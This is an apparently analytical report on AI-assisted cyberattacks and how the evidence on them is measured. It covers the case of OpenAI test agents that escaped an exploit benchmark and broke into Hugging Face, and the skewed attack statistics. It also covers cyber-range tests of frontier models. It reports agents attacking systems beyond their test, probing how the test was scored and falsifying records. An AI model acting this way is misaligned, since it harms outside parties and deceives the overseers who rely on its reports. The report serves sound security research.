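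OpenAI had records that could have explained the break-in, but it didn't make the connection either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Its staff had already missed warnings. In late June they traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym test and decided they didn't need to stop it. A new alert on 19 July led to another investigation, which at first had no apparent link to Hugging Face.

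The companies made the connection on 20 July by comparing traces of the attack. OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. Few attackers will hold the same stolen credential, so it is far more distinctive than a shared method, which thousands may use.

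Hugging Face's list of possible explanations on 16 July didn't include the correct one, and more evidence of the same kind wouldn't have added it. If investigators consider only a criminal group and a state, and the behaviour fits a state three times as well, they may become fairly confident that a state was responsible, even if the behaviour fits an escaped test just as well. OpenAI describes this as the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorisation, so Hugging Face had no precedent. Investigators now have one, and they can ask AI developers early on whether any of their tests are out of control.

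Blaming the wrong attacker could have been dangerous. Bruce Schneier, who writes Schneier on Security, thought that if the model had come from a Chinese company, the result would have been an international crisis. Hugging Face avoided making things worse by not naming the attacker. The case is also a reason for caution about behavioural evidence in other attributions, including Anthropic's for GTG-1002, which relied partly on working hours. Once started, agents can run at any hour, so working hours are no longer a clue when nobody is supervising them.

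### Who checked the findings

OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its main findings about what the agents had done on OpenAI's and Hugging Face's networks. CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI and the forensic specialists for Hugging Face, so neither firm was an independent investigator of the whole case, though that doesn't make their conclusions wrong.

METR and Redwood separately studied the agents' behaviour. Their three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and worked from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, to analyse the material. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. METR wrote that it had lost nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. It stood by its findings but admitted that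 its wish to keep AI companies willing to invite outsiders had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions.

METR also found small falsifications by the agents in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, so even the developer's records needed checking.

HiddenLayer's analysis is the most independent, because neither company gave it any data. HiddenLayer found two public storage areas that the agents were using during the attack, and retrieved 510 of the 544 files it had catalogued. The files cover only about eight and a half hours of the campaign, many are encrypted, and HiddenLayer acknowledges that analysis of the files alone can't prove where they came from. Still, they allow a rare outside check on an AI-assisted attack, and they support the companies' account of a fast, repetitive intrusion by agents looking for information about a test.

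### What the case shows about capability

The intrusion is strong evidence that, by July 2026, AI agents could break into a company's live systems with no human directing them. People had set up the test and asked the models to exploit software inside it, but the agents chose Hugging Face as a target and decided how to proceed. In the GTG-1002 campaign, people chose the targets and approved each break-in. The claim that Google discovered the first fully automated AI attack in November can therefore apply only to attacks that somebody launched deliberately.

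The agents also found several flaws that the software's makers didn't know about. OpenAI calls the systems the agents attacked "hardened", but noze puts more emphasis on ordinary mistakes. One account had far too many rights because of an old configuration error, and important credentials were stored where the agents could reach them. Hugging Face users had also left working credentials exposed online. Many companies make such mistakes, so the result is still worrying, but we can't infer from it how the agents would have done against a company that had avoided them.

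OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. It has since found that the models' tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software used in its products. This is reassuring about accidents but less so about criminals, because the experiment measured how often models attack systems they weren't asked to attack, and a criminal would ask them to attack. To stop a criminal, OpenAI would have to rely on refusals, classifiers and account bans, which this incident didn't test.

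A research model that OpenAI never planned to release carried out most of the intrusion. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month, played a smaller part. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent repeated a break-in method on another server, but Hugging Face's systems blocked its attempts to go much further. Others copied a small amount of private data. These agents also had access to discoveries and credentials shared by other agents, so their results aren't a fair measure of what a customer could have done with GPT-5.6 Sol, even without safeguards. In August, OpenAI, which has an interest in presenting the problem as one for the whole industry, predicted that many other models, including open-source ones, would soon have comparable capabilities.

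The agents also had resources that few attackers could match. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them for the tests, and some could reason for far longer than its products allow. A criminal would have to pay for that computing power or steal it. A criminal would also have to worry about getting caught, while these agents left working credentials in public storage. HiddenLayer estimates that a human team would normally have spread the observed work over weeks or months. But the team would spend part of that time waiting between steps to avoid detection, so the comparison exaggerates how much faster the agents did the work itself.

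Nobody involved had criminal intent, and the agents weren't trying to extort money or damage anything. The case therefore gives no evidence on whether agents could carry out the later stages of a profitable crime, such as negotiating a ransom or laundering the proceeds. It is also much better evidence of autonomy than of uplift, since there was no human attacker for the AI to help.

### Material recovered from an attacker

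Responders sometimes recover an attacker's own files, as Hugging Face did. In February 2026, the company Gambit Security used such files to disclose a breach of nine Mexican government targets. One person ran the campaign for about seven weeks using two AI platforms, according to *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)*, a wiki entry on ai-era.pages.dev. Recovered files could cover the work done on both platforms, while each provider's records would cover only its own. The entry also claims that an operation of this size used to require a team, but the files alone can't confirm that.

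### Binance and the victim's own AI

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. *FBI confirms it thinks North Korean hackers hit Binance* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group. *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) states the hackers' use of AI as fact in its headline, but its summary attributes the claim to security experts who "believe" that North Korean hackers use AI to research targets and deceive people. That is a plausible view of how these hackers work in general, but it isn't evidence from Binance's systems.

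Binance released its own findings on 3 November. The hackers had used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and an internal AI tool, according to Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*. A reader could easily miss that the AI tool belonged to Binance in a headline such as The Korea Herald's *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* is clearer, and reports a security expert's view that these tools became part of the hack.

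Unlike most victims, Binance ran the AI tool itself, so it may have a record of what the hackers made it do. That record could show whether the tool made any difficult decisions or simply had access that the hackers needed. If the tool mostly provided access, an administrator's stolen password might have worked just as well, and the theft, despite its size, would reveal little about the offensive abilities of AI models.

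## How common AI-assisted attacks are, and why the figures disagree

Nobody knows what share of cyberattacks involve AI. Headlines have put it at 31 percent and at 80 percent. The 31 percent figure comes from a count of breaches that began with a software flaw, whether or not the attacker used AI. The 80 percent figure comes from a paper that MIT took offline after security researchers criticized its method.

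### What a rate needs

To work out what share of attacks involve AI, an investigator needs a defined population of attacks, such as every ransomware attack reported to the police in one country in 2026. The investigator also needs a consistent test for AI use and a count of the attacks made without AI.

The data needed to measure how common AI-assisted attacks are is hard to get. Victims miss some attacks and don't report others, and hardly anyone records the ones that fail. "Used AI" might mean that an AI agent carried out the break-in or that someone asked a chatbot to correct an email. Ruling out AI use is even harder, because a model can help with an attack without leaving any trace.

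Suppose an investigator picks 100 ransomware cases at random, finds clear evidence of AI in 20 and can rule it out in 5. The other 75 are unknown, so the true share of these cases that involved AI is between 20 and 95 percent. From the same evidence, an investigator who counts the unknown cases as free of AI will report 20 percent, and one who excludes them will report 80 percent (20 of 25).

Mengesha and colleagues used public data to try to count breaches caused by AI-enabled attacks on financial companies with at least 1,000 employees. They compared the year to October 2024 with the year to October 2025. In one database of AI incidents, they found one matching entry for the first year and two for the second. In another, they found three and four.

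No public source sorted the industry's breaches by whether AI was involved. Mengesha and colleagues therefore counted an attack as AI-enabled if AI supported it in any way, and assumed that this was now true of nearly all sophisticated attacks on the industry. These companies suffered a handful of AI-enabled breaches if we count only published cases, or a great many if we accept the assumption.

Even with that assumption, they couldn't establish a trend. In the breach data they used, cases at large financial companies fell from 117 to 50 while cases across the whole industry rose by about 40 percent. They attributed the fall to noise, partly because different organisations contribute data each year. They also needed to know how many attacks were attempted, including failed and undetected ones, but found no way to estimate this. They labelled the question "unclassifiable", but thought that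 government authorities, which receive breach reports directly from financial companies, might have enough data to answer it.

### What banned accounts can reveal

AI providers have detailed data on attackers who use AI, but the missing rate can't be calculated from it, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 people attack companies in a year, and 400 of them use one provider's model, 100 to write malware and 300 to research their targets. Requests for malware are easier to recognise, so the provider catches 70 of the malware writers and only 30 of the researchers. It bans 100 accounts and correctly reports that 70 percent of them were used to write malware.

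People who wanted malware made up 25 percent of those who misused the model and 10 percent of all attackers. Of the 1,000 attackers, 400 (40 percent) used the model, but the provider can't calculate that share because it never sees the other 600. If those 400 had been among 10,000 attackers, the share would have been 4 percent and the provider's records would have been the same.

The records do still show what the people it caught were trying to do.

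### Anthropic's 832 accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, by three Anthropic employees (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), is the largest published study of this kind. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It leaves out other accounts banned in the same period because Anthropic didn't know enough about how they had been used.

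Anthropic summarized the activity of each of the 832 accounts and matched the techniques in it to MITRE's catalogue, which gave 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. Malware development was the most common, with 560 accounts (67.3 percent) having used Claude for it.

That figure is a share of selected accounts, so it doesn't mean that AI wrote the malware in two-thirds of attacks. One attacker can hold several accounts, and an account's owner may have carried out many attacks or none. The category is also broader than its name suggests, since Guru and colleagues include custom scripts and automated account management among their examples. The figure also doesn't show whether the malware worked or ever reached a victim. Anthropic's screening includes rules for recognising malware, so people who asked for it may have been more likely to get caught.

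Only 54 accounts, or 6.5 percent, used Claude to spread through a victim's network. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers use models mostly for preparation and much less once they are inside a network. That is fair for the accounts they studied, but including attackers who used Claude inside networks without getting caught could change the conclusion considerably.

Anthropic also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of points for how threatening the person seemed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential harm. Because the points are added and not multiplied, somebody who built working malware still gets a substantial score even if there is no known victim. Guru and colleagues describe the score as a measure of how concerning a case is, not a prediction of whether an attack will succeed.

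The share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from 33.5 percent in the first half of the year to 56.1 percent in the second. Activity also shifted somewhat toward work inside victims' networks, where searches for user accounts rose by 8.9 percent and automated data theft by 6.2 percent. The development of malware and other tools fell by 12 percent, and phishing fell by 8.6 percent.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk. They also write that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but that doesn't follow from a rising percentage. The share of risky accounts would rise even if their number fell, as long as the number of less risky accounts fell faster.

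### The withdrawn 80 percent figure

The 80 percent figure comes from *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), a working paper on ransomware. The paper attributed 2,272 of 2,811 attacks, or 80.83 percent, to groups that used AI. Michael Siegel directs a cybersecurity research group at the MIT Sloan School of Management, and two of his three co-authors worked for Safe Security, a company that sells security software.

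The paper classed whole groups as AI users instead of looking for AI use in each attack. Its 2,272 attacks are all those it listed for eight groups in 2024, including 815 by LockBit and 548 by RansomHub. Because LockBit was classed as an AI user, all 815 of its attacks counted, even if AI played no part in most of them.

The total of 2,811 is just as doubtful. It equals the sum of the 2024 column in a later table, which lists yearly attacks by the top ten "AI associated" ransomware groups. The 80.83 percent therefore appears to be eight groups' share of the attacks by those ten, leaving out every other ransomware gang. The table also includes the remaining two groups, Play and Medusa, as AI-associated, so by the paper's own labels the share should have been 100 percent.

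The evidence that these groups used AI was also weak. For four of the eight, the paper cited advisories from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* (Gooding, 2025) reports that none of the agency's advisories cited in the paper mention AI. For Akira, the paper cited a web page warning that the group was "poised" to launch AI-driven attacks in 2025, which is not evidence that it used AI in 2024. The source for FunkSec was more relevant, a report by the security firm Check Point on the group's use of AI, but FunkSec accounted for only 74 attacks. The paper also described WannaCry and NotPetya, two outbreaks from 2017, as examples of AI-powered attacks.

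The claim grew stronger as people repeated it. The paper attributed the attacks in one place to "threat actors utilizing AI", but its summary said that AI "drives" 80 percent of them. An MIT Sloan blog post was titled "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence", according to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*. *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025) told security professionals that the attacks "were powered by artificial intelligence" and that the statistic rested on "comprehensive, real-world data".

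Kevin Beaumont, who also criticised Anthropic's GTG-1002 report, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous". TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) quotes him as saying that the paper claimed, without any evidence, that almost every major ransomware group used AI, and that he knew this was untrue because he monitored many of them. Marcus Hutchins, another security researcher who had tracked some of the groups, objected that the paper counted any group known to use AI for any purpose, and never explained how it had established even that use.

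Beaumont also argued that incident responders still see attackers get in with stolen passwords or through unpatched equipment. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes his conclusion that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing". His point about how attackers get in is a good reason to doubt that AI had transformed ransomware, but it doesn't show that attackers weren't using AI, because one who gets in through an unpatched server may have had a model write the exploit.

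Beaumont also alleged a conflict of interest, though the paper's errors would be just as serious without one. He said that Safe Security used the paper to promote an AI product it advertised as developed with MIT, and that the paper did not disclose that several MIT academics, including Siegel, sat on the company's advisory board. Techzine reports that two MIT professors sat on Safe Security's board and that the company funded the collaboration. The title page did identify two authors as Safe Security staff, but it did not show how closely the company was involved.

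MIT had taken the paper offline by 31 October 2025. TechRadar reports that a note in its place said it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". MIT also gave the blog post a more neutral title. Siegel said the paper's main points were that ransomware groups were using AI more, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies could start preparing. Those points are much more reasonable than the original claim, which gave a figure to two decimal places and so implied that the use of AI had already been measured.

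### Verizon's 31 percent

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) draws on a much broader set of cases, which the American telecoms company collects from almost 100 contributors, including incident-response firms, police forces and insurers. This edition covers more than 31,000 incidents, including over 22,000 confirmed breaches, and its data end in late 2025. Exploiting software flaws was the most common way in, at 31 percent of breaches, while the use of stolen credentials had fallen to 13 percent.

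Several outlets misreported Verizon's figure for vulnerability exploitation as a figure for AI-assisted attacks. The headline of Hackread's *Verizon DBIR* says that AI helped hackers exploit flaws in 31 percent of recent breaches, and ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026) has a similar headline. Devdiscourse's *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says* makes the same mistake. Verizon is partly to blame, because its press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), says that 31 percent of breaches start with vulnerability exploitation "in an AI world".

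AI may well have contributed to the increase, since Verizon also reports that attackers use it to exploit known flaws within hours instead of months. But break-ins of this kind would probably have become more common even without AI, because defenders were falling behind. Organisations fully fixed only 26 percent of the critical flaws that attackers were known to be using, down from 38 percent a year earlier. The median time to fix them rose from 32 to 43 days, and the typical organisation had 50 percent more of them to fix.

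Verizon's findings about what attackers do with AI rest largely on Anthropic's data. Guru and colleagues explain that they gave Verizon 11 months of their data. Mengesha and colleagues report that it covered 793 of the people Guru and colleagues studied. Verizon's finding that the median attacker sought AI help with 15 techniques therefore isn't independent support for Anthropic's figure of 16. Verizon did add a comparison with existing malware. For the typical technique that attackers built into malware with AI's help, it found 55 known malicious programs that already did the same thing. Fewer than 2.5 percent of its observations involved techniques with at most one known example. This suggests that the attackers were mostly reproducing familiar malware, but it doesn't measure how many attackers there were.

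The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts and backed by over 30 countries, describes the same problem with trends. It cites an 87 percent rise in ransomware and other destructive attacks, but judges that AI's role was limited and probably secondary. It warns that incident reports and threat intelligence "rarely allow for confident attribution", because a trend may have nothing to do with AI. The report came out in February 2026, so it may already understate AI's contribution, but newer models don't make it any easier to separate AI's effect from other causes.

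### Grading the evidence

Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues (2026), in *FragBench*, were more careful about what counts as AI use. They collected 24 campaigns as the basis for synthetic attacks to test defences, and graded the evidence that each attacker had used a language model.

| Evidence of AI use | Campaigns | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Directly observed, in a provider's records or in deployed malware that calls a model | 13 | GTG-1002, PROMPTSTEAL |
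| Inferred by a company, or seen only in an artefact never found in use | 5 | Coral Sleet, PROMPTFLUX |
| Unconfirmed | 6 | Attacks on London Drugs and Nova Scotia Power |

Mehta and colleagues searched for campaigns in which AI use was likely, so the 54 percent of their 24 cases in which investigators confirmed it can't represent attacks in general. Some of the unconfirmed cases aren't single campaigns. Two are Microsoft's overall statistics on phishing and deepfakes, and another is an underground market for malicious chatbots. The researchers also added attacks on London Drugs, a Canadian pharmacy chain, and Nova Scotia Power, a Canadian utility, to see whether their method could handle ordinary attacks. Nobody had claimed that AI played a part in either.

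Some of the grades are also debatable. Mehta and colleagues classify HONESTCUE as a directly observed case, although its known samples seem to come from one person's testing.

One of the 13 directly observed cases contradicts Beaumont's claim that AI ransomware doesn't exist. In August 2025, before Beaumont made that claim, Anthropic reported that someone with little skill was using Claude to develop ransomware for sale.

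The most useful part of Mehta and colleagues' grading is its separate category for unconfirmed cases. Siegel and colleagues had no such category, so they counted groups with no good evidence of AI use the same as groups with some. Incident responders could apply the grades to a random sample of breaches and publish a range for the share that involved AI.

### Attackers who run their own models

Even if AI providers counted every misuse of their services, their figures would leave out attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that these attackers can move their AI use "entirely offline and outside any oversight".

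This can make provider data suggest that fewer attackers are using AI when more are. Suppose 1,000 attackers use AI in one year, 900 of them through hosted models, and the providers catch and ban a fifth of those 900, or 180. The next year 1,500 attackers use AI, but 900 of them run open-weight models themselves. If the providers still catch a fifth of the remaining 600, they ban 120. Bans have fallen by a third while the number of attackers using AI has risen by half.

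Attackers who leave hosted models may also differ from those who stay. Those with the skill to run their own models and the most reason to avoid notice seem most likely to leave, which would make the attackers in provider records look less capable than attackers as a whole. But ambitious attackers may risk a ban to use the strongest hosted models. Providers can't tell which effect is larger because they see only the attackers who stay.

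Open-weight models do sometimes turn up in other evidence. Among Mehta and colleagues' 13 directly observed cases, PROMPTSTEAL is the only one whose main model they identify as open-weight. PROMPTSTEAL called its model while running. If APT28 had instead used the model on its own computers to write ordinary malware, the finished program might have contained no sign of it. Investigators might then have learned of the model only by obtaining the attackers' files, as Google did when it found the exposed exploit_agent server. So the scarcity of open-weight models in published cases is poor evidence that attackers seldom use them.

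## How reported attacks compare with controlled tests

Reports of attacks rarely include how many other attempts failed. In a controlled test, researchers choose the model and its tools and count every attempt, so they can measure how often the model succeeds. But they also choose or build the target, which may be much easier or harder to attack than a real company.

### Puzzles, known flaws and simulated networks

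The simplest tests are capture-the-flag puzzles, which human hackers also solve in competitions. A model might get a small website or an encrypted file with a weakness in it, and it scores if it recovers some hidden text (the flag). These puzzles are cheap to run and easy to mark. But each one is known in advance to have a solution, and the model doesn't have to find its way around an unfamiliar network or avoid a security team. Its mistakes also have no consequences.

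Other tests give the model a real, already known software flaw and ask it to write an exploit. British and American government testers used one of these, ExploitBench, on the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it measures whether a model can develop a complete exploit from a given flaw. The test doesn't cover finding the flaw or exploring the victim's network after the exploit works.

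ExploitBench and a harder test, ExploitGym, appeared after older tests had become too easy for models. Anthropic writes that when it released Mythos Preview, no public exploit test was difficult enough to measure what the model could do. The research group Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was much better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, but that the difference was hard to see because the models scored close to the maximum on many of the tests first used to compare them.

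GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 100 percent on ExploitBench and 42.4 percent on ExploitGym, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. But noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored only 39.0 percent on a version of ExploitBench rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder, or the model may have learned about some of the older ones in training.

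The lower score is more useful for judging the threat from attackers. The people behind exploit_agent targeted recently fixed flaws, and Verizon's figures show that organisations often leave such flaws unpatched for weeks. An attacker who could exploit 39 percent of flaws less than three months old would find many organisations that hadn't installed the fix.

An ExploitGym score also means little if the model cheats. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking this test and trying to find out how it was scored. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a separate check of whether Astra leaves a decoy alone while working on difficult ExploitGym problems.

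The most realistic tests use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must work through in many steps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gives an agent a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data, and records whether the agent reaches it. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model continued to improve on puzzles but advanced more on simulated attacks. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company. A month later, a newer version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

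### Zero Energy

AISI deliberately left a route for the model to find in its range The Last Ones, but not in Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had found their own route through Zero Energy.

Zero Energy imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the British government's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections. Its protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators and security software on individual machines. The model started on a computer connected to the network but had no login credentials. AISI told it to gain administrative control of the research section's Windows systems and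 gave it no other guidance.

The times and costs in the table come from Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, is the time of the fastest run, which cost about $50. A typical run took nearly three times as long. Some coverage compared those five hours with the five months AISI spent creating the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it, and gives no indication of how long human attackers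 would have needed.

How the models got in may matter more than how quickly. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this behavior in its earlier ranges. It also goes beyond most of what investigators have reported from criminals and spies, who have mainly used AI to apply familiar techniques faster and to more targets.

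Twelve successes in a row are good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve this range reliably. A model with a true success rate of 78 percent would succeed 12 times in a row only about one time in 20. But all 12 runs used the same network, so they don't show how many other networks the model could break into. It might fail every time on a network with a single obstacle that Zero Energy lacks.

AISI expects to test other developers' models on Zero Energy later, so the result doesn't show whether OpenAI's models are better at this than Claude or Gemini.

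### Why a score can be too high or too low

Zero Energy was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards. It also turned off a Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked the most recent security updates. A configuration mistake let the models reach protected internal services directly, when they should have had to break into other machines first. AISI therefore considers the test closer to an attack by someone who already has a foothold in the network. The next version of the test will separate attacks that start with a foothold from those that start without one.

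Zero Energy also had no security team, so the models didn't have to avoid detection. Separate evasion tests by the AI security company Irregular suggest that this matters. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra succeeded in 100 percent of simulated network attacks, up from 94 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and scored 100 percent on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85. On evasion, Astra scored 52 percent and Sol scored 51. This fits Google's observation that unrestrained agents are noisy. But detecting an attack only helps if defenders respond, and nobody acted in time on the alerts from Hugging Face's security systems.

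Other features of the test could make a model look less capable than it is. AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling" because a better agent framework, a bigger budget or a person steering the model might improve them. AISI also kept the models off the internet, where a real attacker could look things up and download tools.

Test designers have had to become more careful about internet access. AISI used to allow it so that agents would have the same tools as a real attacker. In August it reported that agents had used this access to act against real people outside the test. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and tightened internet controls before resuming most of them. Such controls make the tests safer but less like real attacks.

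A real network may also be easier to enter than a carefully designed one. The attackers in Anthropic's 2026 cases got in through phishing, stolen passwords and unpatched equipment, but Zero Energy has no real users to deceive and no forgotten old systems. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

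A score of zero in a controlled test can be misleading. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but agents running on it had already copied private data from Hugging Face in July, with help from agents running on a stronger model. Real attackers can also help each other by sharing what they discover.

Testers also disagree about what counts as a well-defended target. OpenAI rates a model's cyber abilities "Critical", its highest level, if the model can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says GPT-6 Astra meets the threshold. Irregular thought Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but found that its abilities did not extend to successfully attacking "fully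 hardened targets".

AISI's result supports OpenAI's rating on the second condition, because the models found new ways around Zero Energy's defences, which had passed an expert review. It supports the rating less strongly on the first condition, which concerns many real systems. Irregular's finding could still be correct if its hardest targets had defences that were missing or switched off in AISI's range.

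### From one break-in to a success rate

A real break-in proves that an attack can work under real conditions, which a simulation can't fully prove, but it doesn't show how often the attack would work. Suppose a model can break into 1 percent of companies. An attacker who uses it against 500 companies can expect about five victims and has a better than 99 percent chance of at least one. Researchers who test the same model on ten similar networks have a 90 percent chance of seeing it fail on all of them. They might conclude that the model can't break into companies, while a newspaper reporting on the victims might conclude that it can break into any company.

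A low success rate can still be profitable if attempts are cheap. The median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs was $168 per attempt. At that price, an attacker who succeeded once in 100 tries would spend $16,800 on AI per victim. The lowest ransom that the criminal behind GTG-2002 demanded was $75,000. The $16,800 excludes the cost of getting a model without safeguards, building a framework around it and collecting the money, and most victims may not pay.

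Google DeepMind took a similar approach when it assessed an older model, Gemini 3 Pro. It studied several damaging attacks, worked with experts to estimate the cost of each step, and asked how much AI could reduce that cost. This comes closer to measuring uplift than a puzzle score does, although the result depends on the experts' estimates. AISI didn't measure how much the models in its Zero Energy test could help a human attacker.

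### Why the strongest Claude models are missing from the attack reports

Anthropic's reports of attacks don't cover its most capable models. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic writes that Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests it reports, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym. But the company has found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. This may be because the safeguards are working, because Anthropic is missing the misuse, or because attackers haven't yet learned to use the models' new capabilities.

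The safeguards and access limits probably help. Anthropic says Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model in two forms. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, but only a small number of trusted partners can use it. Anyone can use Fable 5, but SC Media reports that it blocks cybersecurity tasks or passes them to the less powerful Claude Opus 4.8. A test score for Mythos is therefore a poor guide to the help a criminal with a Fable account would get. GTG-50020's failed attempt to reach an unreleased model shows that some attackers want the strongest ones.

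Rerouting could also affect how Anthropic counts its cases. If an attacker signs up for Fable but Opus answers the dangerous requests, an investigator might record the attack as misuse of Opus. The safeguard would still have worked, but the report wouldn't show that the attacker had tried Fable.

Undetected misuse is harder to rule out. If Anthropic had a 20 percent chance of catching each attacker who uses Fable, it would have a 33 percent chance of catching none of five attackers and about a 1 percent chance of catching none of 20. Finding nothing is decent evidence against widespread misuse, but poor evidence against misuse by a few skilled groups. The calculation holds only if each attacker is caught or missed independently. If they all used a method that Anthropic's classifiers can't detect, Anthropic could miss all 20 as easily as it could miss one.

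Timing is also part of the explanation. Anthropic's cases began in December 2025, but it did not announce Mythos Preview until 7 April 2026, so some of the attackers were at work before any model of that class was available. Many attackers may not need one, because a criminal who can already steal data with an ordinary model has little reason to risk a ban for a better one. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC said in November that attackers were combining hacking frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

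Restricted access probably explains most of Mythos's absence from misuse reports. It is too early to tell how much of Fable's absence is due to its safeguards and how much to attackers being slow to adopt new models. If attackers are behind, Fable should start to appear in misuse reports as they catch up. If it stays absent while attackers move to other equally capable models, there will be much stronger evidence that the safeguards are working.

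### How governments read the evidence

In June 2026, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would fundamentally transform both attack and defence. It said, "The timeline is not years, it is months" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

Three months later, there was much more evidence of flaws being fixed than of additional attacks. Software makers had issued security updates at record rates, but Martin reported in September that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks, and that it was still unclear what the "fundamental transformation" would be. On 3 November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, nevertheless warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. He noted that major companies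 were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux operating system had fixed more than a thousand in a month.

Those fixes are evidence that AI can help people find flaws, but it was mostly defenders who found these. Attackers can also use the fixes as input to systems like exploit_agent. Whether the updates make organisations safer depends on how quickly organisations install them.

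On 24 November, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Three weeks earlier, officials had said that experts hadn't yet observed a rise in exploitation to match the number of flaws found. Both statements could be true, because attackers may have started using AI for attacks they would have carried out anyway, and a marked rise could still be small compared with the record number of fixes.

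The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses involved in these attacks were new, and that the agents' tools gave attackers "no new capability". A week later, after the Zero Energy result, it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. The two posts are compatible because the first describes what attackers are doing and the second describes what the best models can do without safeguards. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* summarises the advice in the second post as exposing fewer systems to the internet and installing security updates within hours.

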